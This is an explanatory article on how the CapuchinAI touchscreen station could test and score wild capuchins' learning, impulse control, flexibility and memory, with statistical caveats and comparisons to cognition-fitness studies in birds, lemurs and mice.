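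Taking the boxes away between study periods would limit the feeding. But it would also give shy and low-ranking animals less time to get a turn, and even after two and a half years, only about half of the wild vervets had used the screen in the second or third step. Setting out several well-spaced boxes for a few weeks at a time might be a reasonable compromise, if the team checks that the monkeys return to their usual routes when the boxes are gone.

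## The tests planned for each monkey, and how they would be scored

Every monkey in the published trial got the same blue square. Harder tests, and matching them to individual monkeys, were still only planned. Emory University describes the team as "developing" experiments on learning, impulse control, cognitive flexibility, and short- and long-term memory. As of early December 2026, the team does not seem to have published any results from its summer 2026 pilot.

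The Star outlines the tests of impulse control and flexibility. The team hasn't said how it will test learning and memory, so the usual laboratory tests are the best guide to what it might do.

### From a name to a test

A station that tailors its tests would work roughly like this:

1. The individual-recognition model names the monkey at the screen.
2. The program looks up the monkey's level in the testing sequence.
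3. It resumes that test where the monkey stopped in the last session.
4. When the monkey has done well enough, the program moves it up a level.

An unfamiliar monkey gets the blue square.

The team hasn't published its rule for step 4, which matters because a monkey could move up by guessing. Suppose a monkey moves up after getting nine choices right in a set of ten, one of the rules in the vervet study. With two pictures to choose from, a monkey that guesses will manage this in about 1% of sets. But if the program checks every set, the same monkey has a 19% chance of passing within its first 20 sets. It would then face a harder test without having learned the easier one.

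A stricter rule reduces this risk but takes longer to meet. *Individualized Target Training Facilitated Transfer of Group Housed Capuchin Monkeys* (Brando, Basom and colleagues, 2021) required more than 83% correct on three consecutive testing days. That is reasonable for captive monkeys, but a wild capuchin may not visit the screen three days in a row.

Levels also complicate comparisons, because only monkeys that pass the early tests get a score on the later ones. An average score for flexibility, for example, would leave out the slowest learners.

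### Learning speed

In a typical learning test, two pictures appear and the monkey gets food for touching one of them. The score is the number of trials the monkey needs to reach a set standard, so a lower score is better.

A clumsy or distracted monkey can look like a slow learner. Brando and colleagues trained ten captive tufted capuchins to each touch a different coloured shape, then showed each monkey only its own shape on a touchscreen. The monkeys still made errors on 12% of trials. Often they had rested a hand on another part of the screen, sometimes while still eating the last reward, or had touched the screen with both hands. The researchers recommend signalling that a trial is about to begin, which a start button on CapuchinAI's screen would do.

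Seven of the capuchins went on to a second experiment, in which they had to pick their own shape over others. Two met the standard on the third day, the earliest possible; two took seven days, and one took ten. The other two did not meet it in 12 days, although they had made no more errors on the first day than the monkeys that passed. The number of days a monkey needs may therefore depend as much on steady attention as on how quickly it grasps the problem.

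Another male could not complete the experiment because he had started touching the screen with his mouth or head, and the computer recorded his answers inconsistently. The Taboga monkeys that kiss the screen could look like poor learners for the same reason.

### Impulse control

The planned impulse-control test is a go/no-go test. Monkeys earn a reward for touching green squares and ignoring red ones. Experimenters often show the "go" stimulus more frequently than the "no-go" stimulus, so that touching becomes a habit the animal has to resist.

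The simplest score is the percentage of red squares that the monkey touches. But a monkey that touches very little will do well on this measure, whatever the colour. Psychologists therefore often use a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"), which compares the two colours:

d′ = z(share of green squares touched) − z(share of red squares touched)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For a monkey that touches 90% of the green squares and 30% of the red ones:

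d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.30) = 1.282 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.81

A monkey that touches both colours equally often scores 0. A higher score means that its touches depend more on the colour.

Sensitivity is not the same as self-control, however. These three imaginary monkeys have practically the same d′:

| Monkey | Green squares touched | Red squares touched | d′ | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
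| Cautious | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Nearly full | 40% | 2% | 1.80 | 1.15 |

The last column measures bias, the monkey's general readiness to touch. It is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed, so a negative number means that the monkey tends to touch. The eager monkey touches red squares 15 times as often as the one that is nearly full, and most people would call it more impulsive, but d′ is designed to exclude that difference. Reporting both d′ and bias would therefore be better than reporting only one. Bias may reflect hunger more than character, so the fairest comparison is probably between the first few minutes of each monkey's session.

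A monkey that walks away could also be scored as ignoring a red square, so the program should count a red trial only if the camera still shows the monkey in front of the screen when the trial ends. This matters even more if the station rewards ignoring red, as The Star's description suggests, because a monkey sitting idly by the tray would then get banana on every red trial.

A short session gives only a rough score. The 95% confidence interval for the eager monkey's d′ runs from about 0.9 to 2.8 with 20 squares of each colour, and from 1.5 to 2.1 with 200 of each. Because of the planned limit on rewards per session, a monkey would need many visits to complete those 400 trials.

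### Flexibility

The flexibility test is a reversal learning task. Once the monkey has learned the first rule, the station swaps the colours, so the monkey must now touch red and ignore green. Researchers can score the test by how many trials the monkey needs to learn the new rule, or by how often it keeps touching the old colour.

A monkey that learns the first rule quickly tends to learn the second quickly too, whether or not it is flexible. Different ways of correcting for this can rank the same monkeys differently. Suppose monkey A needs 60 trials to learn the first rule and 90 to learn the second, while monkey B needs 30 and 60. B has the better raw score because it learned the second rule in fewer trials. The two are equal on the difference, since both needed 30 extra trials. A is better on the ratio, since it needed 1.5 times as many trials for the second rule as for the first, while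 B needed twice as many. The team should choose its measure before looking at the data.

Forgetting can also look like flexibility. A monkey that has partly forgotten that green is rewarded after a month away has less to unlearn, and may adopt the new rule faster than one that remembers perfectly. Because such gaps are inevitable in the wild, the station could start the session with the old rule and swap the colours only if the monkey still gets it right.

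Motivation also affects these scores. In *Inhibitory Control, Shifting, and Working Memory Updating Domains form Cognitive Phenotypes*, Wen, Malchin and colleagues (2026) gave six rhesus macaques a task in which they had to work out which shape or colour earned tokens. The researchers changed the answer every 25 to 37 trials. Repeated mistakes fell from 7.3% to 5.9% when a correct answer earned more. The macaques also showed a small version of the difficulty that reversal learning is designed to measure. They needed 8.5 trials to find the right answer if it had been a wrong answer in the previous round, compared with 7.5 if it was new.

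The planned test also takes impulse control, because when the colours swap, the monkey has to hold back from green squares that it has been touching for hundreds of trials. If monkeys that do badly on the first test also do badly on the second, this could be because both tests take impulse control. A version with two pictures side by side, one of which always earns a reward, would separate the abilities somewhat better.

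One advantage of reversal learning is that it is widely used. ManyManys' *MM1 study kickoff flyer* (2026) announces a project in which laboratories will test many kinds of animal with a shared reversal-learning protocol. If the Taboga station used the same protocol, its results would be much easier to compare with those from other species.

### Short- and long-term memory

Laboratories often test short-term memory by showing the animal a picture, blanking the screen and then asking it to pick the same picture from several. The simplest score is the percentage of correct choices. Wen and colleagues tested macaques with delays of 0.3 to 5.1 seconds and found that accuracy fell as the delay grew.

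But accuracy also depended heavily on how similar the pictures looked. The macaques chose correctly 81% of the time when the wrong pictures looked very different from the right one, and only 49% when they looked similar. An animal with poor eyesight could therefore appear to have a poor memory. The drop in accuracy between short and long delays is a better memory score than the overall percentage. A monkey that falls from 85% to 60% as the delay grows is losing information over time, while one that falls only from 65% to 60% probably never took in the picture properly.

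Distractions are another problem, since a forest has many of them. When Wen and colleagues flashed an irrelevant object on the screen during the delay, accuracy fell from 68% to 57%. A dominant monkey walking up to the box could easily have a larger effect, and the tested monkey's score would then reflect its social position as well as its memory.

Testing long-term memory requires a longer wait but little new equipment. Eight monkeys had retained the link between screen and food by the end of the 2025 trial. The researchers could show them the blue square again after a year and compare how soon they touch it with how soon newcomers do.

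For harder tasks, the usual score is the percentage reduction in the trials a monkey needs to relearn the task. A monkey that first needed 40 trials and later needs ten scores 75%. A monkey that had completely forgotten the task would still score above zero if it had become better at touchscreen tests in general. Giving it a new task of the same difficulty would show how much of the improvement comes from general practice. Some monkeys may also have watched others use the screen between tests, which could raise their scores.

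### Red, green and colour vision

Many white-faced capuchins, including all the males, probably can't tell a red square from a green one by hue. This could undermine the impulse-control test, because a monkey that can't see the difference will touch both colours equally often and score a d′ of 0, and so will a monkey that sees the difference but can't stop itself.

Colour vision varies among capuchins for a genetic reason. The retina detects colour with cells called cones, and capuchins have one gene, on the X chromosome, for the cones that respond to medium and long wavelengths. Hogan, Fedigan and colleagues (2018), in *Trichromatic perception of flower colour improves resource detection among New World monkeys*, describe three versions of this gene in white-faced capuchins, with cones most sensitive at 532, 543 or 561 nanometres. A male has one X chromosome and so only one version. He also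 has a separate short-wavelength cone, so he has two kinds of cone and is called a dichromat. A female that inherits two different versions has three kinds and is a trichromat, like most humans. A female with two copies of the same version is a dichromat.

Hogan and colleagues studied capuchins in the Santa Rosa forest. Of the 110 monkeys they list by type, all 52 males and 21 of the 58 females were dichromats. They give a total of 132, which doesn't match the individual figures. *Fruit scent and observer colour vision shape food-selection strategies*, also from Santa Rosa, reports that 51 of 75 monkeys were dichromats, which it describes as red–green colourblind. About two-thirds of the monkeys in each study were dichromats.

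These classifications come from DNA, and the monkeys' behaviour fits them. Hogan and colleagues found that trichromats were nearly twice as likely as dichromats to turn up at small patches of flowers. They also calculated how visible one red flower would be against green leaves, on a scale where 1 is the smallest difference an animal can see in ideal conditions. The flower scored 11 to 28 for trichromats and 0.75 to 2.16 for dichromats.

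*Color Discrimination in the Tufted Capuchin Monkey, Sapajus spp* (Goulart, Bonci and colleagues, 2013) reports a direct test of color vision in ten tufted capuchins. The monkeys had to touch a square patch that differed from its surroundings only in hue, and each monkey's performance matched its genes. The monkeys at Taboga are untufted, but the genetic pattern is the same in both kinds.

A dichromat may pass a red–green test by using brightness. It has only one kind of cone for that part of the spectrum, so it can't tell a change of hue from a change of intensity, but it can see that one square is darker. Pure green on an ordinary screen is much brighter than pure red, so many males might well learn the planned task. When Hogan and colleagues added lightness to a computer model that sorted flowers from leaves, the model did better for every type of dichromat and slightly worse for trichromats.

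If the team doesn't control brightness, some monkeys will solve the task by colour and others by brightness. Sunlight on the screen may reduce the brightness difference. Males, which would be relying on brightness, would then make more errors at midday, and researchers could mistake this for a sex difference in impulse control.

Matching the brightness of the two colours with a light meter isn't enough, because such meters are calibrated to the human eye. A red that looks as bright as a green to a person will look darker to a monkey whose cones are most sensitive at 532 nanometres. Brando and colleagues matched their coloured shapes with a light meter. Goulart and colleagues avoided the problem by building each picture from circles of six brightness levels, arranged at random, so that a monkey could not find the target by its brightness.

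That method would make the red–green test a fair test of colour vision, but most capuchins would be unable to pass it as a test of impulse control. The simplest solution is to use colours that every capuchin can distinguish, such as blue and yellow, and still vary the brightness at random. Goulart and colleagues trained their monkeys on hues that dichromats should be able to see, and all ten learned the task. The Taboga team would have to be careful with blue, though, since the monkeys have already learned that a blue square means food.

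Different shapes would avoid the colour problem, but they may be harder to learn. The capuchins that Brando and colleagues tested seemed at first to rely mainly on colour. When another shape had the same colour as their own, they didn't reliably choose correctly on the first attempt.

If the team keeps red and green, it should at least find out which monkeys are trichromats. The Santa Rosa researchers did this using DNA from droppings, without catching the animals. Teams that adapt the station to other primates would need to check those species' color vision too. *Importance of Achromatic Contrast in Short-Range Fruit Foraging of Primates* notes that howler monkeys are routinely trichromatic.

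### When the touch goes on the wrong record

Misidentifying monkeys distorts the scores of those that rarely visit the most. Suppose a frequent visitor makes 500 touches and the model credits 15 of them (3%) to a monkey that has made only 20. The second monkey's record then contains 35 touches, 43% of which are not its own. The frequent visitor's score hardly changes, because it has lost only 3% of its touches.

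The model could produce a record like this even with an overall precision of 97% or more. The example assumes the worst case, where all the errors fall on one monkey, but that isn't far-fetched, since the Tibetan macaque model tended to confuse one female with a relative.

Touches credited to the wrong monkey can change the conclusion. If the rare visitor guessed between two pictures and got half of its 20 touches right, while the frequent visitor was right 95% of the time, the mixed record would be 69% correct, and the rare visitor would seem to have started learning.

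Naming errors also affect what the monkeys experience. A monkey that rarely visits could move up a level because of another monkey's answers and face a test it was never prepared for. Or the station could mistake a monkey that is still learning to touch green for one that has moved on to the reversal, and give it no food when it correctly touches green. Researchers can correct the record afterwards, but that won't undo what the monkey has learned from the mistake.

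One remedy is to accept a name only when the model's confidence is high. If a stricter threshold removed 12 of the 15 wrong touches and five of the 20 right ones, the rare visitor's record would contain 18 touches, of which three (17%) belonged to the other monkey. That record would be much more accurate, but the threshold also discards a quarter of the visitor's own touches, which were already few. The station could also wait for a clearer view before choosing a test, while the monkey is still at the screen.

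People can check the rest, because the station records video of each visit. They should start with the monkeys that have the fewest touches. A random check of one touch in ten would find only one or two of the 15 errors, but checking the 35 touches credited to the rare visitor would find all of them, provided the checker knows both animals. The job is small enough that the team could do it after every session.

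Researchers can drop trials that remain doubtful even on video, but this may bias the scores. The model's confidence is most likely to be low when a monkey turns its head, kisses the screen or jostles with a rival, and the monkey is also likely to answer badly at those moments. Dropping these trials could make a distracted monkey look more able than it is. The team should report how many trials it dropped for each monkey and whether including them changes the scores much.

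### Separate abilities and stable scores

Even perfectly recorded scores are useful only if they reflect something lasting about the monkey. The macaque study by Wen and colleagues gives more support to the idea that scores are stable over time than to using one test to represent a whole ability.

In each session, the six macaques did all four tasks on touchscreens in their home cages. Besides the rule-changing and picture-matching tasks, they did a working-memory updating task, in which they had to keep choosing an object they had not chosen before. The fourth task tested inhibition, using a cue that drew the monkey's attention to one side of the screen, sometimes just before a target flashed on the other. Wen and colleagues ran 338 sessions, 51 to 62 per monkey, which lasted almost two hours on average.

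The researchers calculated 39 measures of performance and checked how consistent each was from session to session, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Twenty-nine reached at least 0.5, and those based on accuracy reached at least 0.96. But five of the six measures of how gains and losses affected performance were no higher than 0.21, so not all the measures describe stable traits.

The macaques also had distinct profiles. One did well on everything, two were relatively weak at shifting between rules and at working memory, and three were weak at inhibition. The profiles were consistent in roughly nine sessions out of ten.

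Inhibition did not behave like a single ability. Measures of how well the monkeys resisted different kinds of interference had an average correlation of 0.02, which is close to zero. A statistical method that looks for common patterns behind many measures found one pattern for shifting and learning, one for updating working memory, and two for inhibition. The two inhibition patterns were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.23. None of these measures required a monkey to refrain from touching a square, so the go/no-go test may measure another kind of inhibition.

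Six animals are very few for conclusions about how primate minds are organised, and one of the three profiles belonged to a single monkey. The 338 sessions don't solve this, because they are much better evidence of how the same six animals vary from day to day than of whether monkeys in general that are good at one thing are good at another. Weak correlations between single tests are also normal, and Wen and colleagues cite human studies in which they range from about 0 to 0.17.

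The macaques also did far more testing than a wild capuchin is likely to do. Researchers measure the stability of a score by its repeatability, the share of the total variation that comes from lasting differences between individuals:

R = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

Suppose capuchins' true averages on a test differ with a standard deviation of five percentage points, while each monkey's score varies from session to session with a standard deviation of ten. For a single session, R = 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2, so most of the difference between two monkeys' scores is noise. Averaging over several sessions reduces only the session-to-session variance. R rises to 0.5 with four sessions per monkey and 0.8 with 16.

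At Taboga, hunger, weather and rivals will probably make scores vary more than they do in a home cage. The team could measure this by giving each monkey the same kind of test again a few months later, with new pictures so that memory of the old ones doesn't help. It should also add a second, quite different test of impulse control. If a monkey's scores on the two impulse control tests don't agree, the researchers can still report how it did on the green and red squares, but they shouldn't call the monkey impulsive.

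## Connecting test scores to the monkeys' lives

The researchers want to know why some monkeys do better on the tests than others, and whether this affects their lives. In the New York Times report reprinted by The Star, they ask whether a severe drought early in life affects a monkey's cognitive development, and whether a good short-term memory helps it find food. Benítez calls a link between cognition and fitness "the total end goal".

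Answering any of these questions requires a reliable score for each monkey, a record of its life, and enough monkeys to tell a real pattern from chance.

| Question | Test score | Record of the monkey's life |
|---|---|---|
| Does an early drought affect cognition? | Any of the planned tests, taken at similar ages | Birth date, rainfall, mother's condition |
| Does short-term memory help a monkey find food? | Memory test | How much food each monkey finds, and how quickly |
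| Do high scorers live longer or leave more offspring? | Any of the planned tests, preferably taken young | Dates of birth and death, number of surviving young |

The project's GPS tracks aren't enough to answer the question about food, because capuchins travel in groups and a track shows where the group went, not which monkey found the fruit. Someone would have to follow one animal at a time and record what it ate. The test could also measure the wrong kind of memory, since remembering a picture for a few seconds may have little to do with returning to a fruit tree a week later.

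### Nine years of records

The Taboga records start in 2017, although Emory University mentions "decades". The oldest monkeys with a complete record are therefore about nine, and capuchins can live past 30. A typical female born in 2017 had her first infant around 2023 and may have had a second since. Researchers won't be able to count the lifetime offspring of her generation until the 2040s.

Males are harder to follow. One born in 2017 has probably left his group by now, and if he joined a group that the project doesn't watch, the observers can't tell whether he is alive. The records of older adults of both sexes cover their later years but not their infancy, so they can help show whether high scorers survive longer, but not whether an early drought affected these monkeys.

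A drought also affects the whole forest at once. Infants born in the same dry year share everything else that happened that year, such as an outbreak of disease. If the researchers compared them with infants from one wet year, they couldn't separate the effect of the drought from other differences between the two years, however many monkeys they tested. They need several droughts, and Taboga may not be the best place to study them, because its river and irrigation canals hold water all year. The infants that a drought harmed most may die before anyone can test them, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

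A US government grant seems to support work on such questions. *Using AI to understand social and environmental influences on wild primate behavior*, a summary on the medical research listing website FindATrial, describes a University of Michigan project funded by the National Institutes of Health. The project aims to build an "AI Forest" and find out how social and environmental challenges affect the behaviour of wild white-faced capuchins in Costa Rica, using seven years of data. The name "AI Forest" matches Benítez and Abernethy's 2022 proposal, and the dates would fit Taboga, but the summary doesn't name the forest or mention touchscreen tests, so the connection is likely but unconfirmed.

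### How many monkeys it takes

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two things go together, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one), or −1 if one falls as the other rises. The number of monkeys needed to detect a correlation is roughly:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r)]² + 3

Here atanh is a standard function that makes the uncertainty in a correlation easier to calculate. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing that threshold if the correlation is real.

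| Monkeys tested | Smallest correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.28 |

A correlation of 0.65 would be very large for this kind of research. It would mean that differences in, say, memory scores accounted for 42% of the variation in how much food the monkeys found. A correlation of 0.28 is much more plausible and would account for 8%. To detect a correlation of 0.2, the team would need about 194 monkeys, slightly more than the 187 that researchers estimated live in the whole forest.

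Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. With 16 monkeys, a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.2, any significant positive result would be at least two and a half times the true value.

Unreliable scores make things worse, because random errors weaken the observed relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the other measure)

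The reliability of a test score is its repeatability. If the true correlation between memory and finding food is 0.5, the memory score has a reliability of 0.5, and the measure of food has a reliability of 0.8, the researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.32. They would need about 76 monkeys to detect it, compared with 29 if both measures were perfectly reliable. Extra sessions with monkeys that already visit the station may be the easiest way to improve the study, because they would make the memory score more reliable.

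### Chickadees and their feeders

Mountain chickadees provide some of the best evidence that a wild animal's test score can be related to its lifespan. These small North American songbirds hide tens of thousands of pieces of food in autumn and find them from memory in winter. Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees*, tested 227 wild birds and recorded how long they lived.

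Each bird wore a leg band with an electronic tag. The researchers hung feeders in groups of eight, each with a motorised door and a perch that read the tag. Only one feeder in the group opened for a given bird. The bird's score was the average number of wrong feeders it tried before reaching the right one. Guessing would give an expected score of 3.5. After four days, the researchers assigned every bird a new feeder and tested reversal learning for another four days.

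Birds that remembered their first feeder better lived longer. The average lifespan was 2.1 years, and the model predicted 3.1 years for the best performers and 1.2 for the worst. The relationship also held among the 178 birds that survived their first winter, so deaths among inexperienced young birds didn't explain it. But reversal learning, measured in 207 birds, had no clear relationship with lifespan.

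This makes sense because the feeder test closely resembles what a chickadee does all winter, while reversal learning plays no known part in finding hidden food. It is a warning for Taboga, where the planned test of flexibility is a reversal task. Studies of other birds are little more encouraging. *The quick are the dead* (Madden, Langley and colleagues, 2018) found that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild. *Artificial selection for reversal learning reveals limited repeatability and no heritability* (van den Heuvel, Quinn and colleagues, 2023) found that a great tit's reversal scores were not very consistent and that the ability did not seem to be inherited.

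In the chickadee study, the food rewards were unlikely to explain why the good learners lived longer. Every bird got a seed at the end of every trial, however many mistakes it made, and good learners completed no more trials than poor ones. In CapuchinAI's harder tests, a monkey that answers correctly will get more banana than one that doesn't, and the extra food could affect its health. The rations are small, so the effect is probably slight, but the team should compare how much each monkey eats.

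Results on breeding are less clear. Welklin and colleagues mention their earlier finding that females invested more in reproduction when paired with males that had better spatial memory. A later study of the same species, *What's in a mate?*, found only weak evidence that spatial ability affects which birds pair up, and the patterns differed from the researchers' predictions.

### Great tits and magpies

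Great tits were using a battery-powered testing box in the wild ten years before the CapuchinAI trial. In *Taking the Operant Paradigm into the Field* (2015), Morand-Ferron, Hamblin and colleagues describe what they call the first fully automated experiment on colour learning in free-ranging animals. Over two winter months, 80 birds of four species completed 5,128 trials, an average of 64 each. That is a good number for a field experiment, but only 8% of the great tits in the population visited and used the device, according to Harrison and colleagues.

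Researchers tested Australian magpies by hand, which is slower than automated testing but lets them approach particular birds. *Smarter through group living?* (Smulders, 2018) discusses an experiment in which 56 wild magpies from 14 groups took tests of inhibition, associative learning, reversal learning and spatial memory. Birds that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and birds in larger groups did better overall. Ashton and colleagues also report that females with higher overall scores hatched more clutches a year and raised more young to independence.

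Smulders asks whether the four tests all measured intelligence or only motivation. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* reports that food intake, body size, fear of new things and time spent on the task did not explain why magpies in larger groups did better, which makes simple hunger or nervousness less likely. But the 56 birds came from 14 groups, and all the birds in a group share its size and territory, so the effective sample for this question is much smaller than 56.

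*Heritability of cognitive performance in wild Western Australian magpies* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) compared the learning scores of mothers and their offspring to study where the differences come from. The university's announcement, *Social smarts trump genetics when it comes to cluey magpies* (2024), reports that having a clever mother did not guarantee that a young magpie would do well, and that young from larger groups learned better than those from smaller ones.

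The team then tested young magpies at three ages during their first year. The University of Western Australia's *Social network connections linked to smarter magpies* (2025) announced that a magpie's social interactions in that year affect its intelligence. The journal article's title, *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings*, describes only a relationship. That relationship could also arise if quick learners attract more company, or if healthy birds are both more sociable and better at the test.

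Magpies that were attacked more often by members of their own group did better on a learning test, while those that started more fights tended to do worse. But *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine* (2026) found no relationship between scores and how often magpies met other groups or other species. The Taboga team could test whether the same is true of capuchins, since the groups it studies meet unusually often.

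### The evidence from a wild primate

The main evidence in primates comes from gray mouse lemurs, tiny nocturnal animals from Madagascar. Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, trapped 198 of them and kept each for up to three nights at a time. The lemurs had to open boxes, remember the baited arm of a maze, reach around a transparent barrier and pull in food on a strip. The researchers then released them and monitored their survival through regular trapping.

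Each of the 147 lemurs that had done at least three of the tests received a combined score. A lemur whose score was one standard deviation worse had about a 36% higher risk of dying at any given time (95% confidence interval 6% to 76%). More exploratory lemurs also lived longer, although they did worse on the tests.

None of the four tests clearly predicted survival by itself. Low reliability may be one reason. When the researchers retested 19 lemurs on the maze, the repeatability was only 0.21, which would make any measured correlation less than half its true size.

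African striped mice showed nearly the opposite pattern. In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023) tested 143 wild mice and found that problem-solving and inhibitory control were related to survival, but a combined measure of intelligence was not.

With so many possible scores, the Taboga team could easily find a relationship by chance. If it tested four abilities against three outcomes and none were related, it would still have a 46% chance of at least one significant result, assuming the 12 comparisons were independent. The team should publish its main prediction before it looks at the results.

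### Whether cognition is the cause

Even a strong correlation between test scores and survival would not show that cleverness helps monkeys live longer. A healthy monkey may concentrate better at the screen and be less likely to die. A high-ranking monkey may get more practice at the tests and better food. A mother in good condition may raise an infant that learns faster and is stronger.

Healy (2025), in *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition*, argues that body size and condition contribute most to reproductive success, which makes any effect of intelligence hard to isolate. She accepts that some studies have found survival benefits, but thinks there is still no clear and compelling evidence that better cognition leads to more offspring. Her verdict is stricter than the magpie team's, and seems reasonable given how many other things affect breeding.

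Reproductive success could also raise test scores, since a parent with many young to feed has more reason to solve a problem. Cauchard, Angers and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Test of a Causal Link*, tested this explanation at 150 wild great tit nests on the Swedish island of Gotland. They added two chicks to 57 nests, removed two from 54, and swapped chicks in the other 39 without changing the number. They then covered the entrance of each nest box with a door that the parents could open only by pulling a string.

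Parents with enlarged broods were no more likely to solve the problem, so having more chicks didn't seem to make birds better solvers. In 2012, pairs in which both parents opened the door raised more young than other pairs, regardless of how the researchers had manipulated the brood, but in 2013 there was no such difference. Pairs with at least one solver brought food to the nest more often in both years, which suggests how problem-solving might help them raise young.

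The experiment is good evidence against one explanation, but solvers may still have been healthier or had better territories. To test whether cognition itself causes success, researchers would have to change an animal's cognitive ability and nothing else, which is hardly possible in the wild.

The Taboga team can't add infants to a capuchin family to see whether breeding success affects test scores, but it can test monkeys before they breed, so that their later breeding success can't have caused their scores. It can also adjust for rank, age and health, using its observers' notes and the hormone measurements it already collects. But it can adjust only for things it has measured, and 16 monkeys are too few to adjust for more than one or two at once.

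To answer the question about drought, the researchers could compare siblings, since some mothers will have raised one infant in a drought and another in a normal year. This removes many differences between mothers, though a mother's health may change between the two infants. The team could also test the same monkeys before and after a drought, which would show whether it affected their thinking at the time, but not how it affects infants.

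A station at an older field site might help more than any of these. Emory University reports that the team hopes other scientists will adapt the method for primates with known life histories. Perry's project at Lomas Barbudal has followed the same species for decades, so a station there could test adults whose infancy is already documented and who grew up through different droughts.
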